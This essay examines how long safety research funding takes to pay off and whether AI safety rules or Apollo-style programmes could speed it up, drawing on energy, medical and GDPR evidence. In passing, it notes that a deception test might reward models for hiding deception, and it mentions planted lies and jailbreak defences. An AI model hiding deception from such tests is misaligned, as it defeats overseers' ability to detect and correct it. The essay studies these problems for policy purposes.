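A funder who expects to support safety research indefinitely still needs to know when the first benefits will arrive. The delay, or innovation lag, includes the time it takes for a funder to decide to pay, for the recipient to recruit people, for them to do the research, check it and publish it, and for somebody to start using the result. Economists have rarely timed all of these stages in one field. Most of their estimates run from a change in prices or funding to a patent, which leaves out adoption.

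### From money to inventions

Inventors reacted quickly to the oil crisis that began in 1973. Americans filed 10 successful applications for solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. Popp estimates that, across eleven energy technologies, a 10 per cent rise in energy prices eventually raises patenting by about 3.5 per cent, with more than half of the effect arriving within five years. He gives a mean lag of 3.71 years and a median of 4.86, but his coefficient implies roughly the reverse, so the labels are probably swapped.

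Popp's model assumes that inventors judge future prices from past ones, so part of this lag is the time they take to believe that higher prices will last. A government that made a credible long-term commitment might therefore get a faster response than the oil market did. The response can also fade. Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes the decline to further improvements becoming harder to find.

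Companies that already have staff and laboratories can be quicker. *Is There a Lag?* finds that most of the effect of a company's research spending on its patents comes in the first year, although its sample provides little information about longer lags.

Public research takes longer. Popp (2015), in *Using Scientific Publications to Evaluate Government R&D Spending*, studied government funding for biofuels, energy efficiency, solar power and wind power. An extra $1 million led to one or two more scientific papers, some as much as ten years later. Patent applications that drew on the new papers began about a year after the funding and continued for 13 years. Large increases in funding did not reduce the number of papers per dollar. However, in every field except solar, 10 per cent more papers was associated with nearly 2 per cent fewer citations per paper, so funders who try to expand research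 quickly may get slightly weaker work.

Medical research has the longest lags. Companies take nine years on average to go from the first human test of a drug to an application for approval. Popp also cites the economist Andrew Toole's estimate that 17 to 24 years pass between public research funding and an application for a new drug.

Li et al. (2017) linked 365,380 NIH medical research grants to later patents. Only 8.4 per cent of the grants led directly to a patent, but 31 per cent produced research that private companies' patents cited. Older grants were generally more likely to have such a link. Research that did not involve patients kept gaining links to drug patents after the links from patient research had levelled off.

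A citation does not prove that the grant caused the patent. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares research areas that had more or less luck with applications close to the NIH's funding cutoff. An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more private patents. Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for a different disease from the one the grant targeted, so an evaluator who checks only the funded topic, after a fixed number of years, would miss much of the benefit. The same could easily happen with an interpretability grant that turns out to help with AI security.

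| Type of research | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, after a price rise | Higher prices | Patent application | Over half of the effect within 5 years |
| Company research | Spending | Patent | Mostly the first year |
| Public energy research | Funding | Related patent applications | 1–13 years |
| Drug testing | First human test | Application for approval | 9 years on average |
| Public medical research | Funding | Application for a new drug | 17–24 years |

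### What a crisis can speed up

Governments have sometimes got results much faster. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) describes how the United States organised research during the Second World War. On 14 June 1940, the day Paris fell, the engineer Vannevar Bush and a few colleagues urged President Roosevelt to put civilian scientists to work on military technology. Roosevelt created a committee to do this 13 days later. Contractors usually began work weeks or months before signing a contract, and the committee chose those that already had good staff and equipment. This saved time on decisions and recruitment.

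The organisers also sped up adoption. They sent scientists into the field to help troops use new devices, and sometimes built factories before they knew which design would work. Within about five years, the programme had contributed to radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb. But even in wartime, spending grew slowly at first. The committee and its successor, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, committed $536 million over six financial years, only 9 per cent of it in the first two.

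Much of the speed came from earlier research. Gross and Sampat explain that because the work was urgent, researchers took basic science mostly as given. James Conant, the chemist who ran much of the work, recalled that advances in pure science had largely stopped during the war. American radar depended on the cavity magnetron, a powerful source of short radio waves that a British delegation brought to the United States in 1940. Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928.

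The Covid-19 vaccines were faster still. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine less than 11 months later. But Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to modify messenger RNA, the molecule the vaccine uses, so that it provokes less inflammation. Other researchers had learned from MERS, an earlier coronavirus, how to hold the virus's spike protein in a useful shape. Counting from 2005, the vaccine took about 15 years, which is normal for a drug, and the crisis effort took up only about 6 per cent of that time. That percentage is rough because it depends on the starting date chosen.

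The first solar patents of the 1970s may have a similar explanation. In a 1999 draft of his study of energy prices, Popp suggests that inventors took some existing ideas "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling. Patents on new energy sources responded strongly to the current year's prices but not to the previous year's, as we would expect if little new research was needed.

A crash programme in AI safety would therefore work best where the methods already exist. Developers know a good deal about protecting files from theft, so a government could probably help them protect model weights sooner by paying for staff and equipment. It could not do the same for an alignment problem that nobody knows how to solve. This is a good reason to pay for basic alignment research well before anyone needs the results.

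### A formula for the lag

Let f(T) be the share of a policy's eventual effect that has arrived T years after the policy begins. The simplest version assumes that a constant fraction of the remaining effect arrives each year:

f(T) = 1 − e^(−T/τ)

where τ is the average lag in years. If τ is 4, roughly what Popp found for energy patents, 22 per cent of the effect arrives within one year, 39 per cent within two and 71 per cent within five. If τ is 1, the figures are 63, 86 and 99 per cent.

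When the work has to happen in order, the formula is too optimistic about the first year or two, because nobody can adopt a method that researchers haven't found yet. If the decision, recruitment, research, checking and adoption each take 0.8 years on average, one after another, the total still averages four years, but hardly any of the effect arrives in the first year.

| Years since the policy began | 4-year lag, simple formula | 4-year lag, five steps | 1-year lag, simple formula | 1-year lag, five steps |
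|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 1% | 63% | 56% |
| 2 | 39% | 11% | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 75% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

An average lag of one year is plausible for some AI research. Researchers can test many ideas in hours, without waiting to see whether patients recover, and can share the results before a journal publishes them. A frontier developer can also use a new training method in its next model, whereas a power company may have to wait decades to replace a plant.

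Other safety work will be slower, because hospitals adopt new tools slowly and newcomers to alignment have to learn the field first. Basic alignment research is probably more like the public energy research that Popp studied than like a company improving its own product. So a one-year lag seems reasonable for a better test or a software-repair tool that a developer already wants, and four years or more for new theory.

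### How much time is there?

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they are about different things. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that can carry out large research projects by itself by March 2028, though this is a company target, not an independent forecast. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published median forecasts from two of its members for an automated coder that could replace a developer's whole programming staff. One median was mid-2028 and the other was mid-2030.

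In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median probability of AGI before 2100 was 80 per cent, and their median date, assuming it arrives by then, was 2050. Together, these answers imply a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050. All these forecasts could be right, because a system could write software very well and still be a poor lawyer.

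The next table shows how much of the effect would arrive by each date if a policy started at the beginning of 2027.

| Milestone | Date | 4-year lag, simple formula | 4-year lag, five steps | 1-year lag, simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated researcher | March 2028 | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| Automated coder, earlier median | Mid-2028 | 31% | 4% | 78% |
| Automated coder, later median | Mid-2030 | 58% | 44% | 97% |
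| AGI, median expert | 2050 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can largely ignore the lag and choose the research with the largest eventual effect. For someone who expects an automated researcher in 2028, a quick project may be better than a slow one that would eventually achieve three times as much. If the quick project has a one-year lag and the slow one goes through the five steps over four years, the quick project delivers 0.71 units of benefit by March 2028 and the slow one about 0.07.

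But safety research can still be useful after the milestones have passed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the first AGI might be safe enough and a later, more powerful system might not. A method that is ready in 2031 could still prevent a disaster in 2033. So funders who expect the milestones soon should favour quick projects but still fund some slow ones.

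### Will AI speed up safety research too?

An optimist could reply that the lag measured in the past is irrelevant because AI will shorten it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they give two reasons why frontier progress might help alignment. Stronger models are better subjects for research on the dangers of strong models, and they may also be able to do this research themselves, as automated alignment researchers already do on some well-defined problems.

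That may not be enough, because f(T) depends only on the ratio of T to τ. Suppose a dangerous system is four years away (T) and the average lag is also four years (τ), so 63 per cent of the effect arrives in time. If AI makes both capability and safety research twice as fast, T and τ both fall to two years and the share is still 63 per cent. AI raises the share only if it speeds up safety research more than capability research.

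It could easily help less, because people have to do some of the work at their own speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that democracies need time to debate and pass laws, and that institutions adjust slowly to new technology. If one of the four years is spent on decisions and adoption that AI cannot speed up, the lag falls only to 2.5 years, and the share that arrives in time drops to 55 per cent. Funders could shorten the lag by deciding in advance, for example by approving a grant that starts automatically when a new model passes a certain test.

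### Slower development

Another reply is to lengthen T by slowing capability research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing shortens it, and they therefore expect less safety progress by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. If racing doubles the speed of development, for example, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

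For example, suppose a generation stays at the frontier for a year and safety methods for it take an average of a year to develop. About 63 per cent of the methods will be ready before the next generation arrives. If racing cuts the time at the frontier to six months, only about 39 per cent will be ready in time. The loss is smaller if methods developed for one generation also work on the next.

Racing may also reduce the value of the research. Many safety researchers test whether a model is dangerous, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that knowing this is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Companies in a race also tend to shift effort away from safety, so researchers would have less time and less help.

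The main objection is that alignment researchers need frontier models, so slowing the frontier slows them too. This would be decisive if they learned everything useful about a model in its first few weeks. They probably learn less each month but still learn something, so slower development helps, though doubling the time would less than double the benefit. It helps most with problems that current models already have, and least with those that will appear only in much stronger models.

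Short delays make only a modest difference when the lag is long. Suppose delays like those some developers announced in late 2026 pushed the arrival of an automated researcher from March to June 2028. With a four-year lag and the simple formula, the share arriving in time would rise from 27 to 31 per cent. A two-year delay would raise the share to 56 per cent, provided funders kept paying for safety research in the meantime.

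## Whether safety rules induce innovation

Governments can also make developers pay for safety research themselves, by requiring safer systems. A developer can respond to such a rule by inventing a better safety method, but it can also respond without innovating, by using more of a method it already has or by hiring people to write a convincing report.

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter suggested that strict environmental rules could help a country's companies compete, because the rules would make them innovate. Jaffe and Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), separated three claims that had become mixed up under the name "Porter hypothesis":

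- The weak version is that rules lead companies to look for cheaper ways to comply.
- The narrow version is that rules encourage innovation if they set a goal and leave the method open.
- The strong version is that the resulting innovation earns companies more than compliance costs them.

Suppose a rule makes a developer test each new model for dangerous behaviour, at a cost of $100 million per model. With four releases a year, the developer pays $400 million annually. Research costing $150 million would halve the cost of testing and pay for itself in nine months, so the developer has a reason to fund it, as the weak version predicts. But if the rule prescribes the current test in detail, a cheaper test doesn't count and the research saves nothing, which is the reasoning behind the narrow version. And if a $1 million report is enough to comply, research can save the developer very little.

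The strong version fails in this example. Even with the better test, the rule costs the developer $200 million a year, so the developer comes out ahead only if customers pay at least that much more for tested models. As Jaffe and Palmer explain, a new constraint cannot raise the profits of a company that was already earning as much as it could, so the strong version holds only if companies had overlooked something profitable.

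Companies may also hold back from developing cheaper ways to comply if they expect the regulator to respond with stricter rules, an argument that Jaffe and Palmer credit to McCain. If the regulator in the example doubled the amount of testing once the cost had halved, the developer would be paying $400 million a year again.

### Evidence from environmental rules

Jaffe and Palmer studied 24 American manufacturing industries between 1975 and 1991, using spending on pollution control to measure how strict the rules were. When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 10 per cent, its research spending was about 1.5 per cent higher the next year (an elasticity of 0.15). They detected no effect on its patents.

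Those patents covered every kind of invention. Jaffe and Palmer also describe an earlier study by Lanjouw and Mody, which counted only environmental patents and found that these patents increased one to two years after compliance costs rose. The studies used different data, but together they suggest that rules changed what companies invented more than how much they invented.

Neither result tests the narrow version, because almost all American environmental rules at the time prescribed methods as well as goals. Even when a rule only limited emissions, regulators often derived the limit from a particular technology, and companies that used that technology got permits more easily.

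The European carbon market is more flexible because companies, which need permits for their emissions, can cut emissions however they like or buy more permits. Calel and Dechezleprêtre, in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), used the rules about which installations had to take part to estimate the market's effect on patenting. The market increased low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by as much as 10 per cent, without reducing their patenting in other technologies.

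Unregulated companies did not respond, so the regulated companies' 10 per cent increase raised Europe's total low-carbon patenting by only about 1 per cent, which implies that they accounted for roughly a tenth of the total. A rule for frontier AI developers could cover a much larger share of the relevant research. If those developers did 60 per cent of the research on some safety problem, the same 10 per cent increase would raise the total by 6 per cent.

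### When rules reduce innovation

Rules unrelated to a technology can still discourage research on it. A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of its payroll, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below this threshold.

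Companies just below the threshold may differ from others in ways unrelated to the rules. The economists therefore also looked at what happened when demand grew in a company's export markets. Most companies innovated more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less, presumably because growing would have subjected them to the extra rules.

The economists fitted a model to these data and estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7 per cent. An earlier version of *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* put the loss at 5.4 per cent and attributed four fifths of it to less innovation per company and the rest to fewer and smaller companies. The rules discouraged only incremental inventions. Companies near the threshold still pursued radical ideas, probably because a large success would easily cover the cost of the extra duties.

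AI laws have thresholds too. California's heaviest duties, for example, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A frontier developer is unlikely to stop growing to avoid them, but a company that sells a specialised model might. The French results therefore matter more for smaller AI companies than for those that raise the most safety concerns.

### Privacy law and AI patents

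The closest evidence from AI concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It requires a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The law makes personal data more expensive to use, much as a fuel tax makes petrol more expensive.

In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) sorted AI technologies by how much data they need and examined patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021. AI moved towards data-intensive methods worldwide during the 2010s. To separate the law's effect from this trend, the researchers compared applicants by their exposure to EU markets.

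After the GDPR, applicants more exposed to the law filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones than before. Applicants based in the EU accounted for most of the change. The law also appears to have reduced the total number of AI patents in the EU and strengthened the position of established companies.

The effect was small. *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*, an article about the study, reports that data-saving patents rose by about 1 per cent and data-intensive patents fell by about the same amount. Among EU-based applicants, the changes were 1.6 and 1.5 percentage points respectively. These numbers deserve some caution because the same article gets the worldwide trend the wrong way round. The data also end about three years after the law took effect, which may be too early to see the full response.

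The GDPR is good evidence that a rule can change the direction of AI research, but it is inconclusive about the effect on the total amount of research. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) compares European and American patenting before and after the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the EU's AI Act. EU innovation did not fall in absolute terms after any of the three, and the EU did better than the United States in AI. This is hard to reconcile with the fall in EU patenting that Frey and colleagues report, although patents can rise after a law and still be fewer than they would have been without it.

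The EU introduced the AI Act alongside large public funding programmes, including €43 billion for the chip industry, so growth in AI patents may be due more to the money than to the rules. The GDPR came with no such funding. Tomić and Dragičević found that after the GDPR, the number of privacy patents fell relative to other countries' numbers, while the number of high-quality ones increased.

Martin and von Grafenstein, in *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), reviewed the research and concluded that the GDPR harms European innovation on balance. In one study they describe, German companies' total innovation did not fall up to 2020, but its content changed. Sales of products new to the company but not to the market rose by 1.8 per cent, while sales of completely new products fell by 0.9 per cent. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that many of the "new" products were old ones that companies had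 altered to comply.

In AI, too, a developer could add a warning to its chatbot and have a new version to show the regulator without learning anything that makes the next model safer.

Innovation also followed the GDPR. Companies patented more compliance technology, and a new software industry, mostly in America, grew up to help others obey the law. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) credits the GDPR with spurring differential privacy, which adds noise to results to hide individuals, and federated learning, which trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. But researchers introduced differential privacy in 2006, ten years before the EU adopted the GDPR, so the law may have helped the method spread but did not lead to its invention.

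### What the AI laws require

Four sets of AI rules could now create demand for safety research. Their duties range from testing a model to publishing a document.

| Law | Main duties | Technical work it could encourage | What paperwork could satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, including by attacking them; reduce serious risks; keep the models secure | Tests for dangerous abilities, defences against jailbreaks, protection of model weights | Technical documentation and summaries of training data |
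| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | Risk assessment before release, monitoring of models in use | A framework that describes what the developer already does |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Tools for reconstructing an incident quickly | The plan and a procedure for reporting |
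| Illinois' audit requirement, from 2028 | Submit to audits | Tests that outsiders can repeat, secure access for auditors | Records showing that staff followed the developer's own procedures |

The EU rules probably create the most demand for research, because they require developers to test and protect their models. But a developer can run a weak test and document it thoroughly, so the rules encourage better tests only if the regulator can recognise weak ones.

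California largely lets developers set their own safety commitments, then penalises them for breaking those commitments. This may discourage developers from promising anything that would take new research to deliver. Publishing the frameworks still has some value, since customers and journalists can compare them and embarrass developers whose frameworks are vague.

Deadlines for reporting incidents have a similar weakness. A 72-hour limit runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so it encourages fast reporting but gives the developer little reason to build a monitor that would detect more incidents. A regulator that wanted better monitors could plant harmless test incidents and measure how many the developer notices.

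Audits could induce more innovation if auditors test the model itself, as government evaluators did with computer products under American security standards in the 1980s. Developers would then have a reason to fund research on evaluation methods, and auditors would become customers for it. An audit that only compares records with written procedures would mainly increase demand for accounting and legal work.

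The size of the penalty matters too. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $65 billion. California's limit is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a $1 million fine would not persuade the developer to spend $400 million a year on testing, although the damage to its reputation might.

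### Acting early or waiting

Regulators have to decide how early to act when nobody yet knows how harmful a new technology will be. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models this decision with two competing designs, A and B. Each research success on a design makes it more valuable. Either design may have a hidden harm, which people discover mainly by using the design.

In Gans's model, as with substitutes in the energy model, scientists left alone favour the leading design, even though they are free to switch later. A scientist working on design A expects to earn 2.2 times as much as one working on design B if A has had one success and B none, half the scientists work on each, and each group has an even chance of success.

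Funding design B is insurance against design A proving harmful, but so is improving A. Suppose each success adds 10 to a design's value and A has a hidden harm of 15. After one success, A does more harm than good and should be abandoned. After two, its value is 20 and it is still worth using. For this reason, Gans is more sceptical of early rules that spread research across designs.

This argument depends on the harm staying at 15 while the design improves. If each success increases the harm and the value in the same proportion, a harmful design never becomes worth using. Many safety researchers expect a misaligned system to become more dangerous as it becomes more capable, and in that case a safer alternative is the better insurance.

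Gans finds that making companies liable for harm usually works better than early bans or restrictions. A company that expects to pay for damage considers the risk when it chooses what to research and adopt, and the regulator doesn't have to guess which design is dangerous. Bans also prevent people from finding out whether a banned design was harmful.

Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $10 billion. It would therefore consider only a tenth of the harm, and it might not have to pay even that if the disaster destroyed the courts.

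Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), who study the choice between an old technology and a new one that may cause damage, support earlier action. Gans cites them for the point that AI may be difficult to scale back once it has developed along one path.

A hypothetical new AI system brings benefits of 10 a year for ten years, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it also causes harm of 40 a year. One year of either widespread use or small trials would reveal the harm.

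| Policy | Expected value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, and stop after a year if the system is harmful | 74 |
| Run small trials for a year, then adopt only if the system is safe | 72 |
| Adopt now, with no way to stop later | 20 |

If people can stop using the system, adopting it immediately is slightly better than waiting. If they can't, a year of trials is worth far more than the year of benefits lost by waiting. The value of waiting therefore depends largely on whether small trials can reveal the harm, which is one reason to fund better tests before the systems they are meant for arrive. Small trials would not reveal a danger that appears only when millions of people use a system.

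### The objection that governments cannot steer AI

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, argues in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* that policymakers don't know enough to steer AI well. Even inventors often fail to predict how people will use their inventions. Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, was still looking for uses for it in 1964. Lasers are now used in barcode scanners and surgery.

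EIG mainly responds to economists who want governments to discourage AI that replaces workers without raising productivity much. To identify such a technology, officials would have to predict how companies will use it, how it will affect productivity and employment, and what later inventions will build on it. Mechanical telephone switches put many women out of work in the twentieth century, but they also led to the digital switches behind modern communications. EIG would help displaced workers rather than block the technology that displaces them.

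AI already has a direction without government involvement. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, point out that AI can either automate existing tasks or create new ones for people, and argue that recent technology has favoured automation. If the market neglects a useful direction, government inaction leaves that bias in place.

Writing a safety rule can also take much less foresight than writing a jobs policy. A regulator can require developers to prevent outsiders from stealing a model's weights without having to predict which security method will work best or what people will use the model for. EIG's argument is therefore much stronger against a rule that selects a technology than against one that limits a specific harm. But it still has some force where nobody knows how to measure the harm. A regulator who cannot tell whether a model is deceptive might require a test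 that rewards models for hiding deception.

EIG also warns that large AI companies know more than their regulators and may shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. The GDPR's effect on established companies makes this fear reasonable. Exempting small companies helps, although the French evidence shows that this can discourage them from growing. Public funding for independent evaluators would address regulators' lack of expertise more directly, and EIG objects less to research grants than to regulation.

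### Which version could hold for AI safety

The weak version is plausible for AI security and for testing, where a regulator can set a demanding standard and developers can save money by finding cheaper ways to meet it. It is less plausible for basic alignment research, because a rule can't make developers use a method that nobody has found. A developer facing an impossible standard will lobby against it, stop selling in that market or redefine what counts as meeting it. Even if a rule is good, attackers may turn to models from developers it doesn't cover.

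Safety methods change quickly, so a rule that prescribes one could soon be obsolete. This favours the narrow version, in which rules set goals and leave the method open, but such rules need good measures of safety. For jailbreaks, a regulator could require that an outside team need at least 200 hours to break the safeguards. There is no comparably clear test of whether a model shares its users' values, so for problems like that a regulator may have to require particular precautions instead.

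A safety rule probably leaves a developer that complies better off only where customers notice the improvement, such as fewer everyday errors in a business chatbot. Where the benefit goes to the public, the developer will normally be worse off than without the rule, which is a reason to apply the rule to its competitors too.

Economists will struggle to test these claims by comparing places, because the same few developers sell in Europe, California, New York and Illinois. They could instead compare kinds of safety work within each developer. Suppose work on weight security, which a new rule covers, grows from 2 to 3 per cent of research compute, while work on sycophancy, which it doesn't cover, grows from 4 to 5 per cent. Covered work has then grown by 50 per cent and uncovered work by 25 per cent, so the rule may have increased covered work by about 20 per cent (1.5 divided by 1.25). If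 the developer moved staff from sycophancy to weight security, the true increase is smaller.

The economists would also need a measure of results, such as how long it takes an outside team, working with similar effort each year, to steal a dummy file of model weights or break a model's safeguards. If spending rises but the attackers succeed just as quickly, the rule has produced compliance without innovation. Measurements should start well before a law takes effect. Tomić and Dragičević found that patenting responded to policy signals in the several years before adoption, so a baseline from the month before enforcement would already include part of the response.

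## Budgets on the scale of Apollo, Manhattan and DARPA

A government that doubts companies will respond to grants or rules can run a large research programme itself. The usual models are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed Americans on the moon. Stine's 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, compares them with federal energy research.

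Stine's figures are in 2008 dollars. The table multiplies them by 1.5 to convert them to 2026 dollars, on the assumption that American prices have risen by an average of 2.3 per cent a year (1.023^18 ≈ 1.5). An error of 0.2 percentage points in that rate would change the totals by less than 4 per cent. The last two rows need no conversion, and their shares are based on an assumed American GDP of about $32 trillion. The fourth row gives the budget of DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research.

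| Programme | Years | Total, 2026 dollars | Average per year | Peak year | Share of US GDP in the peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | $33bn | $6.6bn | 1946 | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 1960–73 | $147bn | $10.5bn | 1966 | 0.4% |
| Federal energy research | 1974–2008 | $177bn | $5.1bn | 1980 | 0.1% |
| DARPA | 2026 only | $4.3bn | $4.3bn | – | 0.01% (2026) |
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | 2026 only | $730bn | $730bn | – | 2.3% (2026) |

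The four companies take just over two weeks to spend what the whole Manhattan Project cost, and about two and a half months to spend what Apollo cost. These comparisons adjust for prices but not for the large growth of the economy since then, so they understate how big the programmes were for their time. A programme that took the same share of GDP as Apollo did at its peak would cost about $130 billion a year today.

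### What the money bought

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories. Nobody knew whether uranium or plutonium would be easier to produce in quantity, so the government built plants for both, at Oak Ridge and Hanford. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, these two sites took around 80 per cent of the spending, while the research centre at Los Alamos took 4 per cent. That makes Los Alamos's share about $1.3 billion in 2026 dollars, less than charities expect to give to AI safety in 2026 alone.

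Computing power is alignment research's closest equivalent to those factories. A state programme that only studied existing models could be fairly cheap, but one that trained its own frontier models might cost more every year than the whole Manhattan Project did. OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026.

Apollo's budget also went mostly to hardware, with a third spent on the Saturn V rockets and almost another third on the spacecraft. Kantor and Whalley (2023) report in *Moonshot* that the number of contractor staff working on NASA projects rose from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. Universities accounted for only 1.7 per cent of NASA's total workforce, including contractors, in 1965.

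Safety research could not grow twelvefold in five years by the same means, because it needs researchers more than it needs people who can build to a specification. Suppose a government added the Manhattan Project's average of $6.6 billion a year to the $1.85 billion that charities expect to give, and spent the total on staff. If a 1 per cent rise in pay attracts 1 per cent more researchers, the number of researchers and their pay would each roughly double.

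### Why the programmes succeeded

Stine points out that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each had a single, clear goal and the government as the customer, two advantages that energy research lacked. New energy technologies had to be clean, cheap and reliable all at once, and private companies had to want them. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which supported large projects that industry thought too risky, closed in 1986, partly because oil had become cheap again. Researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* similarly say that the two programmes did not need individuals and companies to adopt a wide range of technologies.

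Control over the work also mattered. The Manhattan Project produced its own bomb material and kept its work secret even from Congress. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave it effectively unlimited funding, which helped because the project cost 15 times its original estimate. Apollo was public, so secrecy is not essential, but NASA still decided what its contractors built. Neither programme had to outbid a private company that was trying to build the same thing.

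These conditions help but do not guarantee success. The Soviet moon programme also had one customer, a clear goal, secrecy and no private rivals, but it never landed anyone on the moon.

Alignment fits the conditions badly. A government can pay for a method, but frontier developers have to use it, and they compete for the same researchers. Secrecy would keep a good method from the developers who need it. The biggest problem is that alignment has no end point. Everyone could see whether Apollo 11 had landed, but a model that passes every known test may still be misaligned. A narrower mission, such as catching 99 per cent of the lies that an outside team trains into a set of models, would have an end point, but success might not carry over to lies that nobody planted.

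AI security fits much better. There are only a few frontier developers to protect, and some secrecy about defences is useful. The programme would also have a clear test, in which an outside team tries to steal a dummy file of weights, though it would have to repeat the test as attackers improve. A state programme may also be necessary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that without government help developers may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. The government would still have to compete with private companies for staff, but there are far more security engineers than alignment researchers.

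The main difficulty with defensive AI tools is that thousands of hospitals, banks and software companies need them, and a tool that works in one may not suit another. A government can at least start with its own computers. In Britain, two pilots have helped find and fix more than a thousand potential flaws in government systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Repairing a particular program is a clear goal, but keeping all important software secure is a permanent job. Secrecy helps only until a repair is ready, because the repair must then reach every user.

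### What Apollo did for the economy

Supporters of large programmes often promise benefits beyond the mission. To test this, Kantor and Whalley had to separate the effect of NASA's spending from its tendency to choose places that already had good companies. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the technologies a space programme needed, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in each county were already working on them. They compared these industries with others before and after the space race began, using data from 1947 to 1992.

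Space industries in the counties with a head start grew 35 to 50 per cent relative to the others. But Kantor and Whalley found no benefit to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties, and little sign that companies became more productive, even decades later. In the published version, they call the economic effects modest (Kantor and Whalley, 2025). According to Florida State University (2026), a dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for ordinary government spending.

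The exact figure is uncertain. In the 2023 draft, the estimated gain was $1.60 per dollar, about the same as for other kinds of government spending, so neither version is evidence that Apollo was unusually good for growth. The study covers manufacturing in large urban counties and leaves out NASA's own laboratories, universities and other countries, so it could miss some wider benefits.

In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor suggests that Apollo's benefits stayed local because the programme mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development. The benefits of basic alignment research might spread further. Whalley advises judging a mission by how much we value completing it. A programme that prevented an AI catastrophe would be worth its cost even if it did nothing for growth, but if it failed, its wider benefits might not justify the cost.

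### Proposals for AI

Samuel Hammond's *We need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (Politico, May 2023) and Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) both propose a large safety programme. The Salon article calls for a "San Francisco Project" that would gather leading researchers to work out how to build safe AI, because nobody yet knows how. This gap in knowledge is a good reason to fund the research but a weak argument for copying the Manhattan Project, which spent most of its money turning known physics into a weapon.

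*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that member states run the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, enforce a moratorium on everyone else, including private companies, and share the benefits. This would free researchers and chips for safety work, but only if the members could enforce the moratorium in countries that had not joined. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* also tentatively favours an international project, and focuses on one led by democracies, including the United States.

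Some proposed "Manhattan Projects" for AI are mainly capability programmes. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme of this kind to race to AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer Apollo as a model because it involved more of society, but they also want the United States to lead in AGI. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (Nolan, 2025) reports a warning from Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks that a Manhattan Project for AGI could backfire. Their warning applies less to a programme that publishes safety methods. But if a safety programme trained frontier models in secret, a rival government might not believe that its purpose was safety.

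In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. He thinks the main obstacle to creating one is that nobody has written a detailed plan that suits the interests of the companies and countries involved.

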